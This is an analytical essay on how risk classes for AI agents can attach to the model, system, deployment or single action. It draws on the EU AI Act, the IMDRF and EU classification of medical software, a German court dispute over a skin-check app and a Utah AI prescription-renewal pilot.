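# Classifying AI agent risk by deployment context and action authority

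## What a risk class is attached to

An AI agent is software, built on a trained AI model, that carries out several steps towards a goal using tools, for example to search a database, send an email, change a record or start a payment. Regulators and companies have begun to sort agents by risk, much as regulators have long sorted medical devices. A risk class is a category that determines which duties and checks apply to a product. People who work on medical devices call these categories classes, while people who work on AI agents mostly call them tiers. Products are classified before anyone is harmed, whereas liability law determines who pays after an accident.

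Most of the substantive duties in the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, apply only to "high-risk" systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes that class as the gateway to the law's most demanding requirements. The company that offers a high-risk system must manage its risks continuously, show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements, and register it in an EU database before putting it on the market. For some products, an independent organisation, known as a notified body, carries out the assessment. A few prohibitions and transparency duties apply outside the high-risk class. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent that screens job applicants' CVs, which triggers the whole regime, with one that summarises meeting notes, which triggers only the transparency duties.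 The two agents can share the same architecture. After a postponement this year, the high-risk duties start to apply in December 2027 for some systems and in August 2028 for the rest.

### Model, system, deployment, action

The legal definition of risk on the European Commission's *Article 3* page combines the probability of harm with its severity. To estimate either, an evaluator must first choose what to assess, and there are four options.

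A risk class can be attached to the model, meaning the trained AI before anyone connects it to tools or puts it to a use. A class at this level places obligations on the company that developed the model. The AI Act does this for general-purpose models, which can perform many distinct tasks and be built into many products. Their providers must supply technical documentation and a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also run evaluations and adversarial tests and report serious incidents.

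A class can also attach to the system, meaning a product, such as an agent, that somebody builds on a model and offers to customers. The system's provider bears the duty, and the class depends on the intended purpose (or intended use), which is what the provider says the product is for in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Medical software is classified in much the same way. Nannini and colleagues explain that when a company builds an agent on another company's general-purpose model, the Act regulates the model and the agent separately and gives each provider its own duties. The organisation that uses the agent, the deployer, also has duties, and it takes over the provider's role if it changes the purpose so that the system becomes high-risk.

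All this assumes that a provider knows how customers will use the product, but companies that sell general-purpose agent platforms often don't. Nannini and colleagues say these companies can either exclude sensitive uses such as hiring, credit and health care, both in the contract and in the software, or build everything for the most demanding tier they can foresee.

A deployment is one agent in one setting, with its users, tools, permissions and oversight. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft for banks and their supervisors, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) choose the deployment as their unit over the vendor, the product and the model. Their description of a deployment covers the model and its version, the surrounding software and its policy settings, the catalogue of tools, the credentials and roles, the operating environment, the accountable owner,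 and when that configuration was in force. They argue that an agent in a sandbox with read-only credentials is a different risk from the same product with live credentials. The vendor's documents can show what the product is capable of, but the institution's own configuration determines what its copy can reach, so the duty moves to the organisation that runs the agent.

Classifying each agent separately can mean there are many to classify. BNY, an American bank, reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its internal platform. Hsu and colleagues accept that such platforms need separate treatment. They propose setting a limit on what any agent built on a platform can do and including that limit in each agent's description.

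Classes can also be attached to single actions, a smaller unit still. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, gives each action its own level of independence, so one workflow can mix levels. At the lowest level, the agent only retrieves or presents information. At a higher level, it acts but needs a person's approval for each consequential step, and higher again, it pursues broad mandates under supervision. These levels record how independently the agent may act, and *AI-GRACE* expressly does not offer them as a measure of risk. Nannini and colleagues sketch a version that does include risk. An action inherits its risk profile from the type of decision, the business process and the domain it belongs to. Live data, such as the model's confidence, then help determine how much human oversight that instance gets. The clinical agents in their survey summarise patient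 records, suggest diagnoses and manage scheduling. Classifying single actions would separate these tasks, which one class for the whole agent would group together.

When risk classes are attached to individual actions, the duty falls on whoever controls the agent while it runs, since nobody else can stop an action when the agent proposes it. Classifying each action separately misses their combined effect. A hundred transfers can each look harmless and together empty an account. For such reasons, *AI-GRACE* has the organisation authorise sequences of actions and total exposure as well as individual actions.

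What a risk class is attached to determines which organisation has to prevent an error and what it has to do. Suppose a bank's agent prepares a payment to the wrong account. If the class attaches to the model, the developer had to test and document the model, perhaps without considering its use in a bank. If it attaches to the system, the software vendor had to assess the product for the use the vendor declared. If it attaches to the deployment, the bank had to check this agent, with these permissions, on these accounts. If it attaches to the action, the bank had to put a control specifically on the release of payments.

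Gardhouse and colleagues find that knowledge and control are split among model providers, system providers and deployers. Model providers generally have more technical expertise and more money, while system providers and deployers understand the setting better. A model provider cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when someone combines the model with particular tools and surroundings. Other risks are easier to deal with at the source. If the model provider stops a model from reproducing sensitive training data, downstream companies don't each have to build a filter for it.

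### One model in four deployments

A worked example helps to keep the units apart. One model, in the same version throughout, runs in four deployments:

- **A.** In a hospital, the agent reads a patient's records and writes a summary for a clinician, who decides what to do next.
- **B.** In a payments department, the agent drafts bank transfers, filling in the payee, the account and the amount. A person releases each transfer with one click, and no money moves without it.
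- **C.** The agent renews existing prescriptions within set limits. No doctor reviews a renewal before it takes effect.
- **D.** The agent answers questions about an organisation's policies. Nobody supervises the answers. The agent has read-only access, so it can look things up but cannot change a record or start a transaction.

Several properties vary across the four, and two of them, autonomy and action authority, are easily confused. Autonomy is how far an agent acts without a person directing, approving or supervising it. Action authority is what the agent's permissions and technical connections allow it to do. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies sorting their own agents into risk tiers, grades action authority from read-only or advisory work, through creating and modifying content, to executing full transactions. The agent in D works alone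 but cannot change anything, while the agent in B prepares something consequential with a person involved at the last step.

The deployments also differ in reversibility, which covers who can undo an action's effects, how fully and how quickly. They differ in affected stakes too, meaning how severe the possible harm is, how many people it reaches and how vulnerable they are. The click in B and the limits in C are safeguards, which a risk class can count or ignore. Inherent risk is the risk before counting safeguards, and residual risk is what remains after counting them.

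Deployment C has a near counterpart in Utah, where the company Doctronic launched an AI agent for prescription renewals in January 2026 under an agreement that relaxes state rules for a pilot. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, the agent may only renew medicines that a licensed provider has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not issue new prescriptions, renew controlled substances or change treatment. The agent may renew 191 common drugs according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, or 192 according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

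Seven months in, the pilot had not reached deployment C, because its first phase requires a licensed practitioner to authorise every request. The company will check a 10% sample of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

The model and the list of drugs can stay the same between these phases, but removing the doctor still changes which renewals reach patients. According to Fierce Healthcare, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases over the first five months, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Counting second opinions, at least one doctor found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, so neither doctor endorsed roughly 3% of the recommended renewals. In the first phase, a doctor can hold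 such a renewal back. Later, it presumably goes to the pharmacy if it falls outside the review sample. I would not rely on the exact figure, because the early sample was small and the doctors were Doctronic's own.

### The argument against a class for the model

The case for classifying agents by deployment starts from this kind of observation. Set out in premises, it runs:

1. Harm comes from actions in a setting.
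2. The same model appears in settings of very different danger.
3. A class imposes one set of duties on everything it covers.
4. So a class attached to the model is too strict for some deployments and too lax for others.

Premise 1 is well supported where agents act directly. Gardhouse and colleagues hold that an agent's risks depend on the environment it operates in, the tools it can reach and the permissions it has. Deployments A and D fit less well because they only produce text. A wrong summary injures a patient only if a clinician relies on it, so the premise fails for half of the example unless "action" includes informing someone who then acts. Regulators of medical software have struggled with this problem for years, and the next three sections use their experience as the hardest test of premise 1. The sections on autonomy, action authority, reversibility and stakes then examine whether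 anyone can grade "actions in a setting" with any consistency.

*Toward Adaptive Categories*, a May 2025 essay by Engin and Hand, is the usual reference for premise 2. They observe that a single large language model may summarise articles in one place and support clinical decisions in another without any fundamental change to the model. Risk, they write, "emerges from deployment context rather than being intrinsic to the system". They credit the point to Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, who see the heterogeneity of AI as a core regulatory challenge and think that general-purpose models make it worse. Engin and Hand offer illustrations rather than measurements, but the CV screener and the note-taker are enough to establish premise 2. Premise 2 does not establish their bolder claim that risk is not intrinsic to the system, because a model's danger can vary with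 its setting even if the model contributes some danger of its own.

The conclusion depends on premise 3. If a regulator sets the model's class by its most dangerous use, taken here to be C, the organisation behind D has to meet requirements designed for prescribing medicines before its staff can look up a policy. If the regulator sets the class by D instead, C reaches patients with the checks that suit a look-up tool. A class in the middle is too strict for D and too lenient for C. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, give another reason to expect poor results whichever class the regulator chooses. The uses of a general-purpose model have so little in common that rule-makers are left with technical properties, such as its size or the computing power behind it, which are often poor proxies for harm. They write that the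 resulting rules are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

The conclusion rules out only the use of the model's class as the sole class. A law can still have more than one layer, as the AI Act does. Leaving the model out of an agent's tier altogether requires the further premise that swapping in a different model, with the same tools and permissions, would leave the danger about the same. That premise seems doubtful, and the section "Whether the model can be left out of the classification" examines it.

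The same argument also applies within a deployment. If a clinical agent both books appointments and suggests diagnoses, these actions differ greatly in danger, so one class for the whole deployment is too strict for the bookings and too lax for the diagnoses. The reasons for still classifying whole deployments are practical. A deployment has an owner, a list of tools and a known group of users, and it is large enough for somebody to notice the combined effect of small actions.

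Whatever a risk class is attached to must also stay stable long enough for the class to be meaningful. Engin and Hand only partly support this requirement. They want to keep categories, but as thresholds on dimensions that are monitored after launch. In their example, a clinical tool starts out as advisory, but clinicians come to trust it so much that they rarely override it. The tool has then gained authority in practice, although nobody has changed its permissions. The section "Declaring, checking and revising an agent's class" covers whether a declared class can keep up with that kind of drift.

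## How medical software gets its risk class

A program that reads scans or scores symptoms can harm a patient without touching them, because somebody may act on output that is wrong, incomplete or late. Older rules for medical devices rank products largely by physical features, such as how deeply a device enters the body, how long it stays there and what energy it delivers. Those features don't help much with a program that only produces information, so regulators rank such software by the healthcare decision its output contributes to. To identify that decision, they start with what the manufacturer declares.

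### The declared purpose

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) is a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. Its *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) gives the usual definition of intended use: "the objective intent of the manufacturer" for how the product is used, as reflected in the manufacturer's specifications, instructions and other information. The intent is objective in that an assessor reads it from documents, so a plan the manufacturer keeps to itself does not count.

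EU law uses the term "intended purpose" and defines it by what the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions for use, in promotional and sales material, and in the clinical evaluation, where the manufacturer assesses the clinical evidence for the product. A claim in an advertisement can therefore affect a product's class.

The declared purpose of software first determines whether it counts as a medical device. The EU's main guidance on this is the *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019) from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which consists of representatives of the member states. The guidance is not legally binding. The MDCG revised it in June 2025. According to Sobande's *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)* (2025), the revision added clarifications but made no substantive changes.

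Software counts as a medical device only if it has a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. It must also do more with data than store it, transmit it or look it up, and must do so for the benefit of individual patients. The severity of the harm a malfunction could cause does not affect whether software qualifies. Software that only schedules appointments is not regulated as a device, even though a lost appointment can delay treatment.

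Fertility apps show how much the declared purpose can matter. MDCG's *Guidance on classification of medical devices* (2021) places an app that estimates a woman's fertile days from her body temperature and menstruation dates, to help her conceive, in class I, the lowest. It places contraception software two classes higher, in class IIb, though that software may also use body temperature. The calculation can be much the same in both products, but the user bases a different decision on it, and a wrong answer has different consequences.

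A product's class does not change when a doctor uses it in a way the manufacturer did not intend. But if the normal clinical use of a device shifts over time, so that its purpose and class no longer match those declared, MDCG says the manufacturer should address this and have the device assessed for the new purpose. This covers the drift that worried Engin and Hand, where clinicians gradually stop overriding an advisory tool. However, it depends on the manufacturer noticing how customers use the product and acting on it.

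### The 2014 grid

IMDRF's framework, often cited by its document number, N12, covers software that has a medical purpose of its own and is not part of a hardware device. A working group led by an official of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) developed it. The group included regulators from Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Japan and Sweden, as well as industry groups, according to the National Law Review.

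The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) begins with sixteen factors that can raise or lower the risk of medical software. They include the patient's fragility, how much users rely on the output, whether users can spot an error, how transparent the method is and how good the clinical evidence is. Only some of these appear in the manufacturer's statement of intended use, and IMDRF condenses those into two. The two factors therefore reflect both what matters for safety and what a regulator can learn from that statement.

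One factor is decision significance, or how much weight the software's output carries in a healthcare decision, which has three levels. Software *treats or diagnoses* if someone will use its output for an immediate or near-term action. This level includes software that delivers therapy through another device or a medicine, and software that detects or diagnoses a disease. Software *drives clinical management* if its output guides the next test or treatment, for example by sorting patients by urgency, detecting early signs of disease or helping a doctor reach a definitive diagnosis. Software *informs clinical management* if its output will not trigger an immediate or near-term action. It may list treatment options or gather relevant information in one place.

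The other factor is the patient's situation. In a *critical* situation, accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health. The disease may be life-threatening, treatment may be major, and the patients may be fragile, as children often are. A *serious* situation involves a disease that progresses moderately and is often curable. Accuracy still matters, for instance to avoid a needless biopsy, but action is not normally urgent. In a *non-serious* situation, the disease develops slowly and predictably, and treatment is minor and usually non-invasive.

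Crossing the two factors gives nine cells and four categories, with IV for the greatest impact on patients or public health:

| What the output does | Non-serious situation | Serious situation | Critical situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs clinical management | I | I | II |
| Drives clinical management | I | II | III |
| Treats or diagnoses | II | III | IV |

In IMDRF's examples, software that analyses brain images to choose a treatment for acute stroke is in category IV. Software that plans radiation treatment for a particular tumour is in category III, because it aids treatment in a critical situation. Software that stores past blood pressure readings for a clinician to review later is in category I.

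Each category in the grid equals the situation's score, from 1 (non-serious) to 3 (critical), plus the significance score, from 1 (inform) to 3 (treat or diagnose), minus two. The one exception is the lowest-scoring cell, which would come out at zero but counts as I. One step in significance is worth one step in seriousness, so software that only informs doctors about a life-threatening disease shares category II with software that diagnoses a minor one. IMDRF describes the categories as relative to each other and does not derive this equivalence from injury data.

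The grid also accounts for human oversight, though indirectly. IMDRF reasons that a user may have no chance to reflect on the output in an urgent situation, but can catch a wrong recommendation in a slower one. A situation is therefore critical partly because nobody may have time to correct the software.

### Rules for applying the grid

If the manufacturer's statement covers several situations, the software goes into the highest category that any of them produces. IMDRF's example is a program that combines laboratory tests to recommend diagnoses for kidney function, cardiac risk and anaemia. The whole program is in category II, even though some of those conditions may be non-serious. Deployment A from the previous section is an agent that summarises patient records for a clinician. If its output only informs, a statement limited to minor illnesses would put it in category I, but a statement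 covering every patient in the hospital would put it in category II because it would include critical patients.

The manufacturer must recategorize the software whenever a change to it alters the statement. IMDRF also wants the statement to describe the product's critical functions, partly so that the manufacturer can tell when an update requires recategorization. Software keeps its own category even when it connects to other devices or serves as a module in a larger system.

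A serious situation also counts as critical if lay people use the software without support from specialised professionals. For example, IMDRF puts a program that calculates insulin doses for diabetic patients in category II, as an aid to treatment in a serious situation. If those patients had no specialist support, this rule would move the program to category III, though IMDRF doesn't mention this when explaining the example.

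In IMDRF's 2014 framework, the technology behind a piece of software does not affect its category. IMDRF calls the software's technical characteristics, its platform and the transparency of its inputs important but irrelevant to this step. A short decision tree and a large neural network with the same statement of intended use therefore get the same category. The manufacturer considers the technical details later, when designing, testing and maintaining the product. Of all the schemes in this field, this framework comes closest to the view that a class should depend on use alone. It can leave out the technology because its categories are not legal classes and carry no duties of their own. IMDRF compares them to the classes used to describe how hazardous a laser is.

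### What the 2025 document adds

In January 2025, IMDRF published *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (N81), which supplements the 2014 framework without changing its grid. N81 also covers software inside hardware devices, which the earlier framework left out.

Much of it concerns how to write a statement of intended use that is specific enough to be useful. A full statement names the medical purpose, the disease or condition, the patients, the users, the setting and any reasons not to use the product. It also describes the software's inputs and outputs and how they fit into the clinical workflow. Four of the details that IMDRF asks for bear directly on how much an error could matter:

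- Users range from patients and carers to nurses, general practitioners and specialist physicians, and they differ in how much of the medical decision is theirs.
- The setting may be a home, an ordinary clinic or a specialised place such as an intensive care unit. Remoteness can matter too.
- The output may arrive early in the course of care, as when software sorts patients by urgency, or late, as when it gives a second opinion on a finished diagnosis.
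- The role of the output describes its relation to the other steps. It may supplement current practice or replace part of it, and later steps may depend on it.

Timing and role make explicit the distinction the 2014 framework draws between "inform" and "drive". A program that marks suspicious areas on an X-ray may determine which patients a specialist sees at all if it is used early. If the specialist has already read the image and uses the program only as a check, a mistake by the program won't affect the patient as long as the specialist keeps to the original reading. IMDRF also lists degrees of autonomy, which the section "Autonomy and action authority" covers.

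"Two otherwise identical products with different intended contexts of use are distinct devices," IMDRF writes, and each needs its own description. This partly supports classifying agents by deployment, but the description does not assign a risk category, and two distinct devices can fall into the same one. More importantly, IMDRF is referring to the context the manufacturer intends, whereas Hsu and colleagues want banks to classify the actual deployment, including the credentials and tools the bank has connected. A medical manufacturer can describe an intensive care unit in general without knowing how any particular hospital has set up its software.

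The 2025 document also takes some account of the technology itself. IMDRF wants manufacturers to describe how far users can understand and check the software's reasoning, because this affects how certain anyone can be about the risk. An opaque model would not move a product to a different cell of the 2014 grid, but it would change the manufacturer's risk assessment.

### How EU law turns purpose into duties

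EU law sorts medical devices into four classes, rising from I through IIa and IIb to III. Most software gets its class from Rule 11, in an annex to *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017). Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment starts in class IIa, and the possible consequences of those decisions can raise its class.

| Class | Software that falls in it under Rule 11 | Examples from MDCG |
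|---|---|---|
| III | Provides information for decisions that may cause death or an irreversible decline in health | Image analysis for treatment decisions in acute stroke |
| IIb | Provides information for decisions that may cause a serious decline in health or a surgical intervention; monitors vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger | App that analyses a user's heartbeat and alerts a physician to abnormalities; continuous monitoring in intensive care |
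| IIa | Provides information for other decisions about diagnosis or treatment; monitors other bodily processes | Ranking chemotherapy options for people with a BRCA gene mutation; routine readings at home |
| I | All other medical device software | App that estimates fertile days to help a user conceive; app that turns chosen symbols into speech |

Little software remains in class I, because almost any medical program provides information that somebody uses for a decision about diagnosis or treatment. MDCG says that providing such information is characteristic of all medical device software. According to a comparison by the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device manufacturers, an app that helps doctors choose and dose drugs that kill cancer cells was in class I under the earlier EU directive and is in class III under the new law.

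Moving out of class I matters so much because a notified body must then also assess the product's conformity, and its involvement grows with the class. Manufacturers normally certify class I products themselves, with exceptions for sterile, measuring and reusable surgical devices. Manufacturers in every class must meet the general safety requirements, evaluate the clinical evidence, keep technical documentation and report serious incidents. According to MDCG, manufacturers of class IIa devices must also update a safety report at least every two years, and those of class IIb and III devices at least once a year. Class III devices usually also need a clinical investigation, which is a study of the device in people, before sale. A manufacturer can avoid one in some cases, for instance by showing that its device is equivalent to one already on the market.

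The manufacturer proposes the class and must justify it in the technical documentation. If the notified body disagrees, either side can take the dispute to the national authority where the manufacturer has its registered office. Class I software usually has no notified body to review the manufacturer's choice.

Unlike the 2014 grid, Rule 11 does not distinguish software that drives a decision from software that merely informs one. It classifies both by the possible consequences of the decision. MDCG restores the distinction through a table that translates IMDRF's categories into EU classes. Category IV becomes class III, category III becomes IIb, and categories I and II both become IIa. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment therefore needs a notified body even if it falls in IMDRF's lowest category.

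MDCG's table puts the chemotherapy program in class IIa because the program only informs the choice of chemotherapy. Without the table, the Regulation's wording seems to point to class III, because a patient who receives the wrong chemotherapy may die. The Johner Institute finds the example hard to reconcile with the wording and thinks the danger to the patient would justify at least IIb. The table is guidance, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Regulation.

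The consultancy's broader complaint is that Rule 11 considers how bad an outcome could be but ignores how likely it is. Almost any medical error can kill somebody in the worst case, so a strict reader could put nearly everything in class III. The complaint has merit, but it combines two probabilities. The first is how often the software is wrong. It is reasonable to leave this out of the class, because it depends on the quality of the individual product and nobody can know it reliably before the assessment that the class is supposed to trigger. The second is how often a wrong output would lead to harm. This depends on whether a clinician is likely to notice the error and what else the decision is based on, and the intended use can describe both. The grid's distinction between informing and driving partly captures this second probability. In a May 2025 draft of its revised guidance, MDCG also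 limits the higher classes to decisions that are "reasonably likely" to have the severe effects if the software's information is wrong.

Judging the patient's situation is no easier. In an IMDRF example, software analyses heart rate to help a clinician diagnose an irregular heartbeat. IMDRF rates the situation as serious and puts the software in category II, which would mean class IIa in the EU. MDCG's heartbeat app also alerts a physician and guides the diagnosis, but MDCG puts it in class IIb. In MDCG's own table, software that drives decisions is in that class only when the situation is critical. The two groups agree on how much the output influences the decision but disagree on how dangerous an irregular heartbeat is. Perhaps they had different patients in mind, but neither description is specific enough to tell.

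Other rules can raise the class further, since the strictest applicable rule determines it. Software that controls a hardware device is in at least that device's class. Under Rule 22, therapeutic devices with a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines the treatment are in class III. Applying this rule, MDCG places cognitive therapy software for depression in class III if it makes a diagnosis and adapts the therapy to it without further input, but in class IIa if a specialist looks at the result and decides on the therapy. Removing the specialist's decision therefore raises the software by two classes, even for the same patient and illness. The plan for the Utah prescription pilot includes a comparable step.

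These are the rules in force. In December 2025 the Commission proposed reforms to them, including a new version of Rule 11. The proposal was still under debate in September, when Trevino wrote about it in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. The next section covers the proposed wording.

### The American routes to market

The United States puts medical devices in Class I for low risk, Class II for moderate risk or Class III for high risk. FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* reproduces the IMDRF grid, but a product's cell in that grid does not determine its class under American law. Some clinical decision support software falls outside the legal definition of a device, an exclusion the next section also covers.

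As Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) sets out, all manufacturers must register, list their devices, run a quality system and report adverse events. What they must submit before sale depends largely on the class:

- The usual route for class II is the 510(k) notification. The manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market.
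- The De Novo route is for devices of low or moderate risk that are new in kind.
- Class III devices need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer has to develop clinical evidence.

The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995, most of them through the 510(k) route. They are most often in class II.

Technology matters more here than in IMDRF's grid. To show equivalence, the manufacturer compares its device with the older one in intended use, technological characteristics and test performance. A new product with a familiar purpose can therefore have trouble showing equivalence if it works in an unfamiliar way. This may soon affect agents built on language models, because their first manufacturers may have no close equivalent to use for comparison. As of June 2026, the Congressional Research Service knew of no device using generative AI that the FDA had authorised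 for sale.

### A melanoma example

Melanoma is a skin cancer that can kill if it isn't found in time. Suppose two manufacturers sell software that works with photographs of moles taken with the same camera. One declares that its software determines whether a mole is malignant, and the other that its software supplies pictures to a clinician, who makes the diagnosis.

One IMDRF example is a diagnostic program that calculates how irregular a skin lesion and the surrounding skin are, maps the growth patterns and identifies the lesion as malignant or benign. Its output is a diagnosis, which puts it in the bottom row of the grid. The situation is critical because the disease may be life-threatening, may need major treatment and may leave little time to act. Software that makes a diagnosis in a critical situation is category IV.

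IMDRF's other program takes pictures, tracks growth or collects other data to supplement what the clinician already knows. The disease is the same, so the situation is still critical. IMDRF treats the program as an aid to diagnosis, so it counts as driving clinical management and falls in category III. Gathering relevant information is also part of IMDRF's definition of *informing*, and on that reading the program would drop to category II. IMDRF seems to choose the higher category because the pictures help to detect early signs of disease, which is part of its definition of *driving*.

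In the EU, the diagnostic program is in class III. Since its first edition, the MDCG guidance has included an example of a version that also controls a near-infrared scanner (Brennan, 2019, *Classifying Software Under MDR, IVDR*). The scanner is in class IIa under Rule 10, which covers diagnostic hardware, and software that controls a device must be in at least the same class as the device. But the software also diagnoses cancer, which puts it in class III under Rule 11, and the stricter rule applies.

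The EU has no single classification for software that "supplies pictures", because that description covers different products. Software that only stores, sends and displays images is not a medical device, but software that measures how a mole changes to support a diagnosis has a medical purpose. MDCG's table puts software that drives decisions in a critical situation in class IIb.

| Declared purpose | IMDRF category | EU class |
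|---|---|---|
| Determines whether a mole is malignant | IV | III |
| Takes pictures and tracks growth to aid a clinician's diagnosis | III | IIb, on MDCG's table |
| Only stores, sends and displays pictures | None, without a medical purpose | None |

A clinician could miss the same melanoma with the software in any of the three rows, but the legal requirements differ. The manufacturer in the top row normally has to run a clinical investigation before selling its product. In the middle row, a notified body still checks the product, but the class alone does not require a clinical investigation. Nobody checks the software in the bottom row under device law.

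A manufacturer cannot necessarily get a lower risk class by stating that the doctor makes the final diagnosis. Elsewhere in the same annex, the European Union defines "direct diagnosis" to include supplying decisive information for a diagnosis as well as giving the diagnosis itself. That definition was written for Rule 10 and does not settle the question under Rule 11, but it gives an assessor good reason to ask what the doctor would have left to judge if the software printed a probability of cancer next to each picture.

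## Disputes over what counts as informing or driving a decision

Device law does not treat sending data as a medical purpose. In 2024, however, a German appeal court ruled that a company needed certification from a notified body before it could offer an app similar to one that only sends a picture of a mole to a doctor. The case depended on the meaning of "provide" in Rule 11. Lawmakers in Brussels and regulators in Washington have had similar difficulty with "inform", "drive" and "recommendation".

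### The skin-check app in Hamburg

Patients use an app from the German company Dermanostic to send photographs of a skin problem to a dermatologist. In the version that led to the lawsuit, they chose the kind of problem from a list and filled in a medical history form, and their answers influenced which questions came next. The dermatologist replied with a diagnosis and, where needed, treatment advice and a prescription. Dermanostic declared the app a class I medical device and certified it without a notified body.

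Its competitor OnlineDoctor sued under German unfair competition law. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that the conformity assessment is meant both to protect patients and to give companies equal conditions, and that a company that skips the notified body gains an advantage over rivals that pay for one. OpenRegulatory, a consultancy for makers of medical software, says the auditors charge €40,000 to €80,000.

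OnlineDoctor's own software was also in class I. According to the medical news site DocCheck, the company had certified it under the older EU directive in 2021, and transitional rules let it stay on the market while OnlineDoctor worked towards class IIa. Both companies were bidding for a contract with Techniker Krankenkasse, a German health insurer. DocCheck suspects that OnlineDoctor was using device law to fend off an unwelcome rival. That may well be right, but it doesn't affect which class was correct.

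On 10 January 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court accepted class I. On 20 June the Higher Regional Court (case 3 U 3/24) reversed that ruling and required at least class IIa.

Rule 11 puts software in class IIa or higher if it is intended to "provide information which is used to take decisions" about diagnosis or treatment. Dermanostic argued that its app only passed on what patients had entered and evaluated nothing. The court disagreed, and CMS's *OLG Hamburg zum Inverkehrbringen medizinischer Software*, a law firm's account of the judgment, gives its reasons. The court found that the rule does not require software to generate the information itself, and that distinguishing "simple" from "qualified" information would only create uncertainty. It also found that the app's information was, for the most part, the doctor's sole basis for the diagnosis, and that a narrow reading would work against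 the Regulation's aim of a high level of health protection.

The court's second ground was the questionnaire. A patient's own guess about the problem and the answers that followed influenced the later questions, so the app affected what the dermatologist learned. It delivered the result of a structured collection of medical data.

On the first ground, passing information on is enough, so almost any medical device that carries clinical data to a doctor is in class IIa or higher. The second ground depends on the choice of questions, so a service that forwards photographs and a fixed form might stay in class I. The court did not have to choose between them, since Dermanostic's app did both. The second ground seems stronger. For the first, the court relied partly on the view that software which makes diagnoses itself already falls under Rule 10, so Rule 11 must be meant for something else. But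 MDCG applies Rule 11 to diagnostic software, including the program that assesses moles, so the rule would still cover plenty of software without a broad reading of "provide".

Critics disputed the first ground. OpenRegulatory objected to an earlier ruling in the same dispute, arguing that it would also make medical devices of a fax machine that receives a medication list, WhatsApp when a doctor messages a colleague, and Microsoft Word when a doctor writes a letter. A&O Shearman's *Telemedicine software under scrutiny* reports a similar criticism and adds that the patient provides the information while the app only forwards it.

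The WhatsApp and Word examples go too far, because Rule 11 classifies only products that already count as medical devices, and the makers of these two declare no medical purpose. A better version of the objection is that Dermanostic's app perhaps should not have counted as a device either, in which case it needed no class. OpenRegulatory points out that MDCG's guidance lists telemedicine systems among communication systems, which are not devices. The court addressed this only briefly, since both companies agreed that the app was a device. CMS presumes that Dermanostic wanted device status to get reimbursement from public insurers and access to tenders.

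A&O Shearman's other objection is that the court should have asked whether this app made a misdiagnosis more likely, since EU law classifies a device by its intended purpose and inherent risks. Forwarding a photograph does not obviously increase that risk, and the dermatologist could ask for better photographs. The court thought an app could belong in class IIa even if it did not make care decisively riskier than a visit to the doctor. *OLG Hamburg Entscheidung über asynchrone Telemedizin birgt Herausforderungen für die Digitalisierung* (2024), from SVDGV, a trade body for more than 170 German e-health companies, makes the related complaint that doctors use paper questionnaires all the time and nobody certifies those.

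A paper form, however, shows every patient the same questions. In an app that adapts, a patient who picks the wrong category at the start may never see the question that would have alerted the doctor, and a doctor who works only from the app is unlikely to notice the gap. It is unclear how often this happens. DocCheck quotes a circular from the German dermatologists' association about a consumer test in which a doctor at Dermanostic mistook a malignant melanoma for a harmless change and advised a visit within three months. The association was warning its members against Dermanostic at the time and had earlier had a cooperation agreement with OnlineDoctor. Even if the account is accurate, both sides can cite it. The doctor made the mistake, and notified bodies do not certify doctors, but the doctor also had only the pictures and answers from the app.

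Dermanostic withdrew the disputed version and launched another with a static questionnaire. It changed the stated purpose to better patient management and again certified the product itself in class I. OnlineDoctor asked the court to enforce the ban against the new version, but the court refused on 23 January 2025, according to Tietjen (2025), in *Unfair competition law consequences of inaccurate risk classification of medical devices*. The two versions differed too much for the old order to cover the new one. The court did not have to decide whether the new version was lawful in class I.

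Dermanostic then obtained a class IIa certificate, which made the dispute largely irrelevant in practice before any court had decided whether using a fixed questionnaire affects the classification. The company's *Medical Device* page, for an app version dated September 2026, gives the purpose as the "structured collection of medical information", which is close to the court's description of the old app.

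The judgment came from urgent proceedings between two companies and does not bind courts elsewhere in the EU, but it has made class I classification harder to defend in Germany. In *Digital health apps and telemedicine in Germany*, CMS warns that such a broad reading risks undermining the role of class I, although several software products remain in that class.

### The Commission's new Rule 11

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a new wording that brings the vocabulary of the IMDRF grid into the law itself. Software used for diagnosis, treatment or a similar purpose would start in class I, and three provisions would move it up:

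- Output for a critical situation, with a "risk of causing" death or irreversible decline, means class III.
- Output for a serious situation, where the patient risks a serious decline or an operation, means class IIb. So does driving clinical management when the situation is critical.
- Output for a non-serious situation means class IIa. So does driving clinical management when the situation is serious, or informing it when the situation is serious or critical.

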